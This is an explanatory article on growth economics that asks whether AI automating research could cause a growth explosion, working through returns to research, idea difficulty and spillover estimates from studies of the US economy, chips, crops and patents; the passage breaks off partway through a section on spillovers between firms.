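# Could AI-automated research cause a growth explosion? What estimates of idea difficulty and spillovers imply

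## How research drives growth, and what would make growth explode

A growth explosion, which economists also call hyperbolic growth or a singularity, is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that output in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. Modern rich economies have not grown this way. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports that income per person in the United States has grown fairly steadily, at around 2 percent a year, for the past 150 years. Growth looks less steady over a longer period, since it sped up with the Industrial Revolution.

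The idea that machines could speed up growth again is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). The mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge in 1993 described machines that improve themselves and soon outpace human thought. Economists have since examined the idea using their existing growth models, for example in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In these models growth comes from research, and economists ask what happens when machines do that research.

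Research can raise everyone's income because ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program only has to be written once. Growth models represent all such ideas as a single level of technology, A. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from each unit of combined capital and labour.

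### The ideas production function

The ideas production function is the equation that gives the speed of technological progress. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it reads:

progress per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research input, for instance the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is the more useful form:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

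The power λ (lambda) captures "stepping on toes", the loss from duplicated work when more people research at once. At λ = 1 there is no loss, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number speeds progress by only 41 percent. Factories do not have this problem, because a second identical factory makes as many goods as the first. But Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one.

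The power 1 − β combines two opposite effects of past discoveries on new ones. Researchers can build on earlier work, which is called "standing on shoulders". An engineer today has the same years of schooling as one a century ago, but can draw on everything engineers have worked out since. The opposite effect, "fishing out", arises because people make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. β (beta) measures the balance between the two effects, which is what "idea difficulty" means here. When β is zero, a further 1 percent improvement always takes the same research effort. When β is between 0 and 1, the next unit of technology still gets easier to add, but the next 1 percent gets harder. When β is above 1, even the next unit gets harder. Older papers write φ (phi) for 1 − β.

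Suppose λ = 1 and an economy's technology doubles. To keep the same growth rate, the economy then needs 41 percent more research if β = 0.5, twice as much as before if β = 1, and four times as much if β = 2.

### Steady growth, and why it needs more and more researchers

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, assumed in effect that λ = 1 and β = 0. The number of new designs per year is then proportional to the number of skilled researchers multiplied by the number of existing designs. Existing designs cancel out of the growth rate, which depends only on the number of researchers, so a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth forever. Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result". He made the assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

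Under this assumption, a constant number of researchers gives constant growth, so doubling the number should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, compared this prediction with the record of industrialised countries and rejected it, because research effort had risen enormously while productivity growth had stayed flat or fallen. (Charles Jones also wrote the 2021 review and is one of the two Joneses cited for 2019.)

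His replacement has β above zero. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ must then rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ ÷ β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r = 1/3, research input that grows by 3 percent a year makes technology grow by 1 percent a year. In this model, known as semi-endogenous growth theory, technology keeps improving if research input stops growing, but at an ever lower rate. Since the share of people who work in research cannot exceed 100 percent, research by people can in the long run grow only as fast as the population.

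In this theory, a one-off rise in research effort raises growth only temporarily. Jones considers an economy whose technology normally grows at 1 percent a year and is temporarily pushed to 2 percent. He calculates that growth falls halfway back to normal after 41 years if β = 1, and after 14 years if β = 3. The growth boost from AI would fade in the same way if AI supplied a large but fixed number of extra researchers.

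### When technology multiplies its own researchers

AI researchers need not stay fixed in number. Trammell describes the simplest case of self-improvement. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Research input is then proportional to technology itself. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ−β)

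Each doubling of technology now doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β. If λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, the larger workforce more than offsets the added difficulty and growth accelerates. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows, even though AI does all the research and the AI workforce keeps growing.

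The table shows how many years a technology takes to reach various multiples of its starting level, assuming λ = 1 and growth of 10 percent a year when the loop begins.

| Multiple of starting level | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 30 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 70 |
| 16 | 15.0 | 27.7 | 150 |
| infinite | 20 | never | never |

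With β = 0.5, each doubling of technology takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to a finite sum and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. With β = 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and technology gains the same absolute amount every year. In the present notation, a general formula from Aghion and colleagues puts the blow-up 1 ÷ [(λ − β) × initial growth rate] years after the start. For β = 0.5, that is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.10) = 20 years.

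Suppose we run the β = 0.5 case again with a constant number of human researchers. Starting from the same 10 percent growth rate, technology is only four times its initial level after 20 years, and its growth rate has halved. Ideas get harder to find at the same pace in both runs, which differ only in whether progress feeds back into the research workforce.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the blow-up date is best read as a time by which some assumption of the model must have failed. For example, Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that β has to rise at some point if there are only so many technologies to discover. An economy could still double many times in quick succession before then.

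A β measured on human research may not hold for AI. Part of the rising difficulty may come from the burden of knowledge: people must learn more and more to reach the frontier of a field. Aghion and colleagues think an AI that can take in far more of what is known might escape this burden. They expect fishing out to remain, since it is a property of the ideas, regardless of who looks for them.

### Output that buys more machines

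So far we have assumed a fixed stock of computers. In a growing economy the stock can grow, which gives technological progress a second way to increase research. Better technology raises output, some of that output goes into more machines, and those machines do more research. This economic loop can work even if better technology doesn't directly make research machines more productive.

Its strength depends on the automated share of goods production. A sector's automated share, f, is the fraction of its tasks that AI and machines do instead of people. Suppose a third of the tasks in goods production are automated, and technology doubles. Output doubles at once. Some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output further and allow more machines to be built. If the number of machines keeps pace with output, output ends up at 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times its original level. In general,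 the exponent is 1 ÷ (1 − f), which grows without limit as f approaches 1.

Aghion and colleagues build this into a model with one automated share for goods and another for research. Ideas also enter goods production with a power of their own, here θ (theta): when A doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^θ before anyone buys new machines. With λ = 1, growth explodes if

r × f(research) × θ ÷ (1 − f(goods)) > 1

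The proof printed in 2019 contained a faulty step. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and the condition stands.

Suppose θ = 1 and machines do a third of goods tasks, about capital's present share of income. If AI does all research, growth explodes when r is above two thirds, which means β is below 1.5. If β is 1, AI has to do more than two thirds of research tasks. If β is 2, automating all research is not enough unless machines also do more than half of goods tasks. Automating more goods production can therefore make up for ideas being harder to find. In the limit where machines do all goods production, Trammell and Korinek find hyperbolic growth for any value of β, as long as machines have some role in research.

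*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two channels in a model without AI. Past knowledge can make the next discovery harder for a given research budget but still speed up research overall, because it raises output and therefore the budget. When the economic loop runs alongside the technological loop of self-improving research, their strengths add together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold to several sectors that reinforce one another in this way.

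These calculations assume that people keep investing a constant share of output. Aghion and colleagues also describe a case where they would stop. If each invention still needs one step by human researchers, and AI makes inventions follow one another almost without pause, then each new product becomes obsolete before it earns back the cost of the human step. People then stop doing research, and growth tapers off.

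### Tasks that machines cannot do

Aghion and colleagues' condition above allows an explosion while people still do some of the work. This result assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), equals 1. The elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, designing experiments and running them, and AI increases the supply of design work a hundredfold while the capacity to run experiments stays the same.

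- With σ = 2, research output rises about thirtyfold, and some research would get done even if nobody carried out any experiments.
- With σ = 1, it rises tenfold, and further gains in design keep raising it without limit.
- With σ = 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and no further gain in design can take it past double.

When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the ones that improve slowly hold back total output. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode only if all tasks are automated. If people still do a fixed set of tasks, however small, those tasks eventually limit growth. When σ is above 1, growth in their model explodes under fairly general conditions even without AI, because accumulating ordinary machines is enough. This is partly why they treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

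Automation can raise growth substantially even if it never covers every research task. Suppose σ = 0.5 and every year AI takes over 2 percent of the research tasks that people still do. A constant number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and in the long run effective research input grows by 4 percent a year. With r = 1, technology also grows by 4 percent a year. That would be a large, permanent rise in growth, but growth would not keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues find, however, that bottlenecks from the tasks people still do would not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

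### Faster AI, double-digit growth and exploding growth

The models show how each of three claims can be true without the others: that AI progress will accelerate, that growth in gross domestic product (GDP) will reach 10 percent a year or more, and that GDP growth will explode. People often treat the three as one claim.

AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate while GDP growth stays modest, if physical tasks are essential and improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues use computing as an example. By 2016 the fastest computers calculated about a hundred billion times faster than those of the Second World War. But power plants had become only modestly more efficient, thermodynamics limited further gains, and economic growth had not accelerated. A sufficiently capable AI, however, would also speed up research on physical tasks, a possibility they model too. If it can do that without hitting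 a physical limit, economic growth would explode as well.

Growth can reach double digits without automated research. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all production, on a fixed supply of land that earns 5 percent of income. Output then grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with one and a half times when capital earns a third of income. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would grow at a constant 20 percent a year, so growth would not explode.

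An explosion can also start slowly. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5 again, with research fully automated and output growing in step with technology, growth that starts at 2 percent a year becomes infinite after 100 years. It stays below 10 percent for the first 80. Neither slow growth in the early years nor a decade at 12 percent would therefore be enough to tell whether growth will explode.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. This occurs in their model when machines do all goods production and technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. We use "growth explosion" here to mean Type II.

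### The units of technology

The returns to research, r, depend on how one measures technology. Suppose one engineer tracks chips by the width of their smallest features and another by the number of transistors in a given area. When the width halves, four times as many transistors fit. For the same research effort, the first engineer records one halving and the second records two doublings, so the second estimates an r twice as large.

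The threshold of r = 1 therefore applies only in units where a doubling of technology doubles research input. Improvements in AI algorithms roughly meet this condition, since halving the computing needed for the same work lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With other measures, the threshold changes. If a doubling of measured technology raises research input by only 41 percent, r has to exceed 2 before growth accelerates. The power θ makes a similar conversion for output, by determining how much a doubling of ideas raises production. An r estimated from chips and one estimated from the TFP of a whole economy are in different units, and comparing either with 1 requires knowing how much a doubling of the measured technology would raise research input.

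## The US economy and computer chips: how fast ideas have become harder to find

The best-known estimates of idea difficulty come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared technological growth with research effort, both for the whole United States economy and for products such as computer chips, crops and medicines. Research effort had risen steeply, and each unit produced much less growth than before. The data imply returns to research, r, of about 0.32 for the whole economy and about 5 for chips. Automating research is not enough to make growth accelerate if r is 0.32, but it easily could be if r is 5 and stays there.

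### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers who work on it:

research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ R

Suppose 1,000 researchers raise wheat yields by 2 percent a year, and thirty years later it takes 4,000 researchers to do the same. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level. In Romer's model, where β is zero, it would not have changed.

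Bloom and colleagues start from research spending because a head count of researchers would miss differences in skill and leave out laboratories and equipment. For the whole economy, they use investment in intellectual property products, a category of the national accounts that includes research and software. They divide it by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree and call the result the effective number of researchers. If such men earn $100,000 on average, $10 million of research spending counts as 100 effective researchers, whether it pays for 100 engineers at the average wage, 50 engineers at double that wage, or 60 engineers and some expensive machines.

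With λ = 1, the ideas production function makes research productivity equal to 1 ÷ A^β. Each 1 percent rise in A then lowers research productivity by β percent, so two growth rates are enough to calculate β:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of A

Assuming λ = 1 has little effect on r. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5 and growth is steady, the same data give a β half as large, so λ ÷ β is unchanged.

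### The whole economy: r of about 0.32

The effective number of researchers in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed flat or fallen. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity falls 5.3 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. It has doubled it about every 18 years, and growth has slowed.

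Technology grew by about 1.7 percent a year over the period. Dividing 5.3 by 1.7 gives a β of about 3.1, and r is 1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32. At this pace, technology takes 41 years to double. After each doubling, the economy needs 8.6 (2^3.1) times as much research to keep growing at the same rate.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, growth can still explode with an r this low. But even if AI did all research, an explosion would require machines to do more than 68 percent of the tasks in goods production (with θ = 1), compared with about a third now.

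Most other estimates of r for whole economies are similar or lower. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) lists several of them. In 2002, Charles Jones considered values that correspond to a β of 3, 5 and 20, and in 2014 he and John Fernald used 2.6. The exception is Michael Peters's 2019 study of the expulsion of people into Germany after the Second World War, which estimates a β of 0.12. That would put r above 8.

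### Chips: r of about 5

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, or grows by 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. To measure the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay that disputes their conclusion, reports that the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole.

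This is why chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. But chip density doubled about 22 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which gives an r of about 5.

| | Whole economy | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology per year | 1.7% | 35% |
| Fall in research productivity per year | 5.3% | 7% |
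| β (second row ÷ first row) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| r (1 ÷ β) | 0.32 | 5 |
| Time for technology to double | 41 years | 2 years |
| Research needed after a doubling, for the same growth rate | 8.6 times as much | 1.15 times as much |

Research productivity in chips fell quickly per year because the industry made so much progress each year. Each doubling of chip density raised the research needed for the next one by only about 15 percent. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of technology raises the research needed for the next one more than eightfold, but doublings take so long that the yearly decline in research productivity looks milder. A growth explosion depends on how much the research requirement rises per doubling, since each doubling also adds research capacity.

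The chip estimate is in units of transistors, and twice as many transistors do not necessarily mean twice as much research. But if AI did all chip research, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of transistor density raised research input by more than 15 percent, which is far less than a doubling.

### Crops, medicines and firms

Estimates for other products are closer to the estimate for the whole economy than to the one for chips. Asterisk reports that yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Research therefore grew by 4.5 to 7.9 percent a year. If we apply the average yield growth to every crop, β ranges from about 3 to 5.3, and r from 0.33 to 0.19.

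For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Research productivity on this measure fell by 3.5 percent a year, according to MIT Sloan. For cancer, the years of life saved per publication have fallen by a factor of 1.2 since the 1970s, and the years saved per clinical trial by a factor of 4.8. To get the same growth, firms need about 15 times as many researchers as they did thirty years earlier.

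Cancer research was more productive in the mid-1980s than in 1975, and only later became less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first. If so, β changes as a field ages, and a long-run average may be too high for a young field and too low for an old one.

### How far the chip estimate can be trusted

Besides semiconductor firms, makers of lithography machines, chemical suppliers, designers of chip software and university physicists help improve chips. Leaving them out makes r too high if their research grew faster than that of the firms in the data, and has no effect if it grew at the same rate. If total effort rose 100-fold instead of 18-fold, it grew by 10.7 percent a year and r falls to 3.3. For r to be as low as 1, effort would have had to grow as fast as density itself, by a factor of about three million, which is far more than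 any plausible recount of researchers would show.

A related problem is that chip designers use computers, which became enormously cheaper over the period. Bloom and colleagues convert spending into researchers with a wage, so a million dollars of computing counts the same in 2014 as a million dollars of salaries, even though it bought far more computing than in 1971. Part of the progress they credit to a small rise in research effort may really come from this cheap computing. It would also be a mistake to credit chip research with everything the industry learned from optics, chemistry and materials science. If AI speeds up chip research while those fields advance at their old pace, the return could be well below 5. (How much fields help one another is the subject of the next section.)

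Physical limits are a more serious difficulty, because r = 5 is an average over the years 1971 to 2014. Neighbouring transistors on the most advanced chips are now about 50 nanometres apart, and the repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre wide. Even if engineers could shrink the spacing to a single unit, they would fit 10,000 times as many transistors into the same area, which is about 13 more doublings, compared with 22 in those 43 years. Transistors would stop working properly long before they reached that size, because electrons would leak through the barriers meant to hold them.

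Engineers can also improve chips without shrinking transistors, for example by stacking them in layers or designing chips for one kind of calculation. The returns to research on these options could be high or low, and the history of shrinking transistors is weak evidence either way. A β of 0.2 may therefore be fairly accurate for the next few doublings but far too low for the twentieth doubling.

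The time needed to build factories also limits how fast chip density can grow. Suppose AI did all chip research and each doubling of density doubled research input. With β = 0.2 and initial growth of 35 percent a year, Aghion and colleagues' formula gives infinite density after 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.35), or about 3.6 years. A leading chip factory takes roughly two to four years to build and equip, so manufacturers would complete one or two generations of factories in that time.

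If every improvement has to wait three years for a new factory, density stays finite at every date. Growth could still accelerate, since each generation of chips would allow more research than the one before and so lead to a larger jump. Aghion and colleagues would call this a Type I explosion. Better chip designs that existing factories can produce would shorten the wait, as would robots that build factories faster. Software needs no factory, which is one reason economists estimate its returns separately.

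### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the output of new ideas from growth. If a seed company breeds a better maize but farmers do not buy it, yields stay flat and the calculation counts the research as a failure. Asterisk uses a similar example to argue that the real problem may lie in markets.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, test this by separately examining how many patents firms get from their research and how firms' growth relates to their patents. They follow the patents of all US firms for 45 years. The data link patents and research spending to Census Bureau records of each firm's employment, payroll and sales, as Coughter explains in a summary for SSTI, an innovation policy group.

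Patents per unit of research input rose over the period, and Fort and colleagues find no systematic decline in patenting once they account for research inputs. The link between a firm's patent growth and its labour productivity growth was also fairly steady. But the growth that patents do not account for declined, so a typical firm now grows more slowly than one with the same patent growth did in the 1980s.

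According to Asterisk, an earlier version from 2025 found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it.

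If Fort and colleagues are right, Bloom and colleagues' measure of idea difficulty includes the effects of other factors, and the true r is higher than 0.32. Weaker competition may be one of those factors. Asterisk cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within the average firm grew as fast as before, while less productive firms gained market share.

But even if markets caused the whole slowdown in TFP growth since the 1930s, the economy-wide r would be only about 0.42. In that case, ideas alone would have kept growth at 1.7 percent a year. Research effort still grew by about 4 percent a year without making growth any faster, so β would be 4 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.4, which gives the r of 0.42. For r to be as high as 1, the same rise in research would have had to lift growth from 1.7 percent to more than 3.5 percent over eight decades, and some other force would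 now have to be taking away about 2 percentage points of growth a year. Weaker competition since the 1970s is unlikely to have had so large an effect.

Patents also do not measure β directly, because the estimate depends on how much each patent adds to technology. Suppose patents per researcher are constant. If each patent raises technology by the same percentage, β is zero. If each adds the same absolute amount, β is 1. If each adds a smaller absolute amount than the last, β is above 1.

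Bloom and colleagues could reply that the average patent now represents a smaller advance, perhaps because firms file more patents for legal or strategic reasons. The 2025 version finds that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which fits this reading. Asterisk instead takes this fall as evidence that markets reward good inventions less. The rise in breakthrough patents supports Asterisk's view, though a patent can inspire many similar ones without raising productivity much.

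The steady link between patents and productivity is also compatible with Bloom and colleagues' theory. The link is between their growth rates, so a firm needs ever more patents, and therefore ever more research, to keep its productivity growing. The chip data support the theory too. Transistor counts measure technical achievement, so weak competition between firms cannot easily explain why each doubling takes more researchers than it used to.

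An AI company can use a better algorithm in its own research as soon as it has one, without winning customers or displacing a competitor, so the technological loop could be stronger than an r of 0.32 suggests. But the economic loop depends on new ideas raising output across the economy. If markets have become worse at spreading good ideas, they may also be slow to spread ideas from AI researchers.

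### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

Ekerdt and Wu accept that the average researcher produces less than before, but think that much of the decline comes from a fall in researchers' average ability. The number of US researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the most talented people were already doing research in 1960, the new recruits were less able on average.

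Nobody has measured research ability since 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model people differ in how much they gain from college, in how good they would be at research, and in how good they would be at other graduate jobs. They choose whether to attend college and then which kind of job to take. Ekerdt and Wu look for the distribution of abilities that best reproduces two patterns in the data:

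- Earnings became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates as college expanded, which is what one would expect if the extra graduates were weaker than the earlier ones.
- Researchers who left for other jobs had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

The model implies that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college, with graduates rising from about 10 percent of the workforce in 1960 to 37 percent in 2017.

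Ekerdt and Wu explain why dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, doesn't correct for changes in researchers' average ability. Suppose a research sector starts with 100 people who each earn $100,000. It grows to 600 people who are half as able on average, and so earn $50,000 each. Total spending is now $30 million. Dividing that by the new average wage gives 600 effective researchers, although the sector has only as much ability as 300 of the original ones. Spending should instead be divided by the price of a fixed amount of ability, which we can't work out from average wages without knowing how ability changed.

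Correcting for ability raises Ekerdt and Wu's own estimate of r from 0.58 to 1.08. They take the number of researchers to have grown by 2.6 percent a year and TFP by 1.5 percent, which gives a β of 1.72 before the correction. A halving of ability over 57 years is a fall of about 1.2 percent a year, so effective research grew by only 1.4 percent a year, which lowers β to 0.93.

This matters for AI because copies of the same model all have the same ability, so a company that runs ten times as many doesn't have to recruit weaker ones. The relevant r for AI therefore leaves out the ability effect but still includes stepping on toes, which would affect AI researchers as well. The correction would also raise the chip estimate. If chip researchers also became half as able, effort adjusted for ability rose ninefold rather than 18-fold, and r is about 7.

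Bloom and colleagues could object that Ekerdt and Wu attribute the entire rise in earnings inequality among graduates to differences in ability. Technology or globalisation, for example, may also have raised the pay of the best-placed workers. In the appendix to the 2026 version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu report that if the rise in inequality due to ability were 10 percent smaller, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15 percent smaller.

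The appendix also contains evidence that does not rely on earnings. Scientists and engineers in a US survey that began in 1997 scored lower on a standard aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 percent fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that a growing burden of knowledge could also explain the drop in citations, even if new researchers are just as able. With data up to 2021, the estimated fall in ability is 53 percent.

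Some fall in researchers' ability therefore seems likely, but it does not imply an r above 1. A sixfold rise in researchers over 57 years is growth of 3.1 percent a year, more than the 2.6 percent Ekerdt and Wu use. With 3.1 percent, the corrected r is about 0.77. Applying the same fall in ability to Bloom and colleagues' longer series raises r only from 0.32 to about 0.42.

The table compares these corrections. Its last column gives the share of goods tasks that machines would have to do for growth to explode if AI did all research, under the same assumptions as before.

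| Measure of research | Correction | β | r | Goods tasks done by machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending since the 1930s | none | 3.1 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Spending since the 1930s | growth slowdown blamed on markets | 2.4 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Spending since the 1930s | falling ability | 2.4 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Spending since the 1930s | both | 1.65 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Researchers since 1960, growing 2.6% a year | none | 1.72 | 0.58 | 42% |
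| Researchers since 1960, growing 2.6% a year | falling ability | 0.93 | 1.08 | none |
| Researchers since 1960, growing 3.1% a year | falling ability | 1.3 | 0.77 | 23% |

The two measures differ mostly because they cover different years and treat the slowdown in TFP growth differently. Research spending grew especially fast before 1960, a period Ekerdt and Wu's data leave out. They also assume steady TFP growth, whereas Bloom and colleagues count the slowdown as a fall in research productivity. When machines do a third of goods tasks, the threshold for r is about 0.67. Estimates of r from spending data stay below that threshold even with both corrections, and estimates from head counts exceed it only after the correction for ability.

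## How much discoveries help later research: estimates of spillovers

Economists use "spillover" for the gains that research gets from past research, from other firms, and from other fields. β already includes the gain from past research, offset by fishing out, so estimates of that gain bear directly on r. Spillovers between firms show how much of the value of research goes to people who did not pay for it. Spillovers between fields determine whether fast progress in software, for example, would also speed up research on medicines.

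### From past to present research

Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for λ and calculated β from two growth rates. Other economists estimate both by regression. They use data on countries, regions or industries to measure how the yearly number of new ideas, usually counted in patents, varies with the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. These studies report φ, which equals 1 − β. If φ is 0.8, a 10 percent larger stock of ideas is associated with about 8 percent more new ideas a year.

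The results vary widely, so Neves and Sequeira pooled them in two meta-regressions, which average the estimates of many studies and test which features of a study raise or lower its result. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018) found an average φ a little below 1. Research Bulletin's *Meta-analytical Spillovers*, a University of Porto newsletter item about this work, puts the average at around 0.8, which makes β about 0.2. It also reports no evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and leave out the rest.

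*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) found an average λ of around 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would raise the output of ideas by only 15 percent. This time Sequeira and Neves found some publication bias, which usually inflates an average, so the true λ may be even lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) uses 0.1 in its simulations.

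Dividing the average λ by the average β gives an r of 1, exactly on the threshold in the simplest model of self-improving research. But when β is this close to zero, small errors in either number change r a great deal:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |

The evidence does not rule out any of these cells. A λ of 0.5 matches a meta-analysis of European regions by Karlsson, Warda and Gråsjö, in which 1 percent more local research spending goes with about 0.5 percent more patents. *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), an earlier version of the work on φ, reported a confidence interval for φ that reached above 1. If φ is above 1, β is negative, and each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. Self-improving research would then explode at any positive λ.

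A low λ would also make an explosion slower. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is 2, as in the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. If technology initially grows 10 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 20 years in the earlier example and after 100 years with the lower values.

Arithmetic is another reason to expect a φ near 1 in patent data, because the stock of patents is the sum of past patents. If patenting grows at a steady rate for any reason, such as more inventors choosing to file, the yearly number of patents rises in proportion to the stock, even if old patents don't help new inventors. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, warns that regressions on trending data can find relationships that do not exist. Only two of the seven studies of this kind in Herzer's review tested all their data for this problem.

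### Why patents and productivity give different answers

Neves and Sequeira's average implies a β of 0.2, while Bloom and colleagues find 3.1 for the whole economy. Part of the gap comes from λ, which Bloom and colleagues set to 1, so comparing values of r is safer. These also differ, at 1 for Neves and Sequeira and 0.32 for Bloom and colleagues, mainly because the first is in units of patents and the second in units of TFP.

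In *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, Abdih and Joutz (2006) estimated how the stock of past patents relates to both new patents and TFP. They used US data from 1948 to 1997 on patent applications, the stock of patents, the number of research scientists and engineers, and TFP. A larger stock of patents was associated with many more new ones, with φ at least 1. But doubling the stock raised TFP by only 10 percent in the long run. Abdih and Joutz suspect that new knowledge spreads slowly into production. Another possibility is that the average patent adds little to knowledge.

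Their 10 percent figure lets us convert the meta-regression averages into units of TFP. At 10 percent per doubling, the stock of patents must double about 7.3 times for TFP to double. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of the stock makes further percentage growth 15 percent harder, so 7.3 doublings make it 2.7 times as hard. Measured in TFP, β is therefore about 1.45. With λ at 0.2, r falls from 1 to 0.14.

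Herzer's figures give a higher value of r. Between 1980 and 2014 the US patent stock grew by 2.8 percent a year. If patents measured knowledge well, output per worker should have grown by 4.3 percent a year, but it grew by 1.6 percent. That output growth corresponds to technology growth of about 1.1 percent a year, or 0.38 percent for every 1 percent of growth in patents. Measured this way, r is 0.38. One of the two conversions gives an r above Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 and the other gives one below it, so the patent studies do not contradict the economy-wide estimate. They also give no reason to think that the economy is near the threshold for a growth explosion, since doubling the number of patents falls far short of doubling research input.

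Some economists accept that φ is about 1 and explain the rising research effort differently. In their theory, Schumpeterian growth theory, a larger economy has more kinds of product, researchers have to spread their effort over all of them, and growth depends on research effort per product. Ang and Madsen, cited by Almeida and colleagues, studied 26 countries from 1870 to 2010. They estimated a φ of 0.98 and concluded that growth in the number of products had cancelled out the growth in research.

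The consequences for AI depend on why the number of products grows. If it grows with the human population, AI could add researchers without adding products, and self-improving research would lead to explosive growth at any positive λ. If it grows as fast as research input, effort per product stays the same and growth does not accelerate. Herzer tested the theory using TFP instead of patents, with data from the United States and 19 other rich countries, and found strong evidence for semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find.

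### From one firm to another

The best-known study of spillovers between firms is *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013). A firm can gain by learning from another firm's research, but it can lose if the other firm uses its discoveries to take away customers. To separate the two effects, the paper measures how similar US firms were in technology, based on the kinds of patents they held, and how closely they competed, based on the industries they sold in. For instance, a maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines may hold similar patents without sharing any customers.

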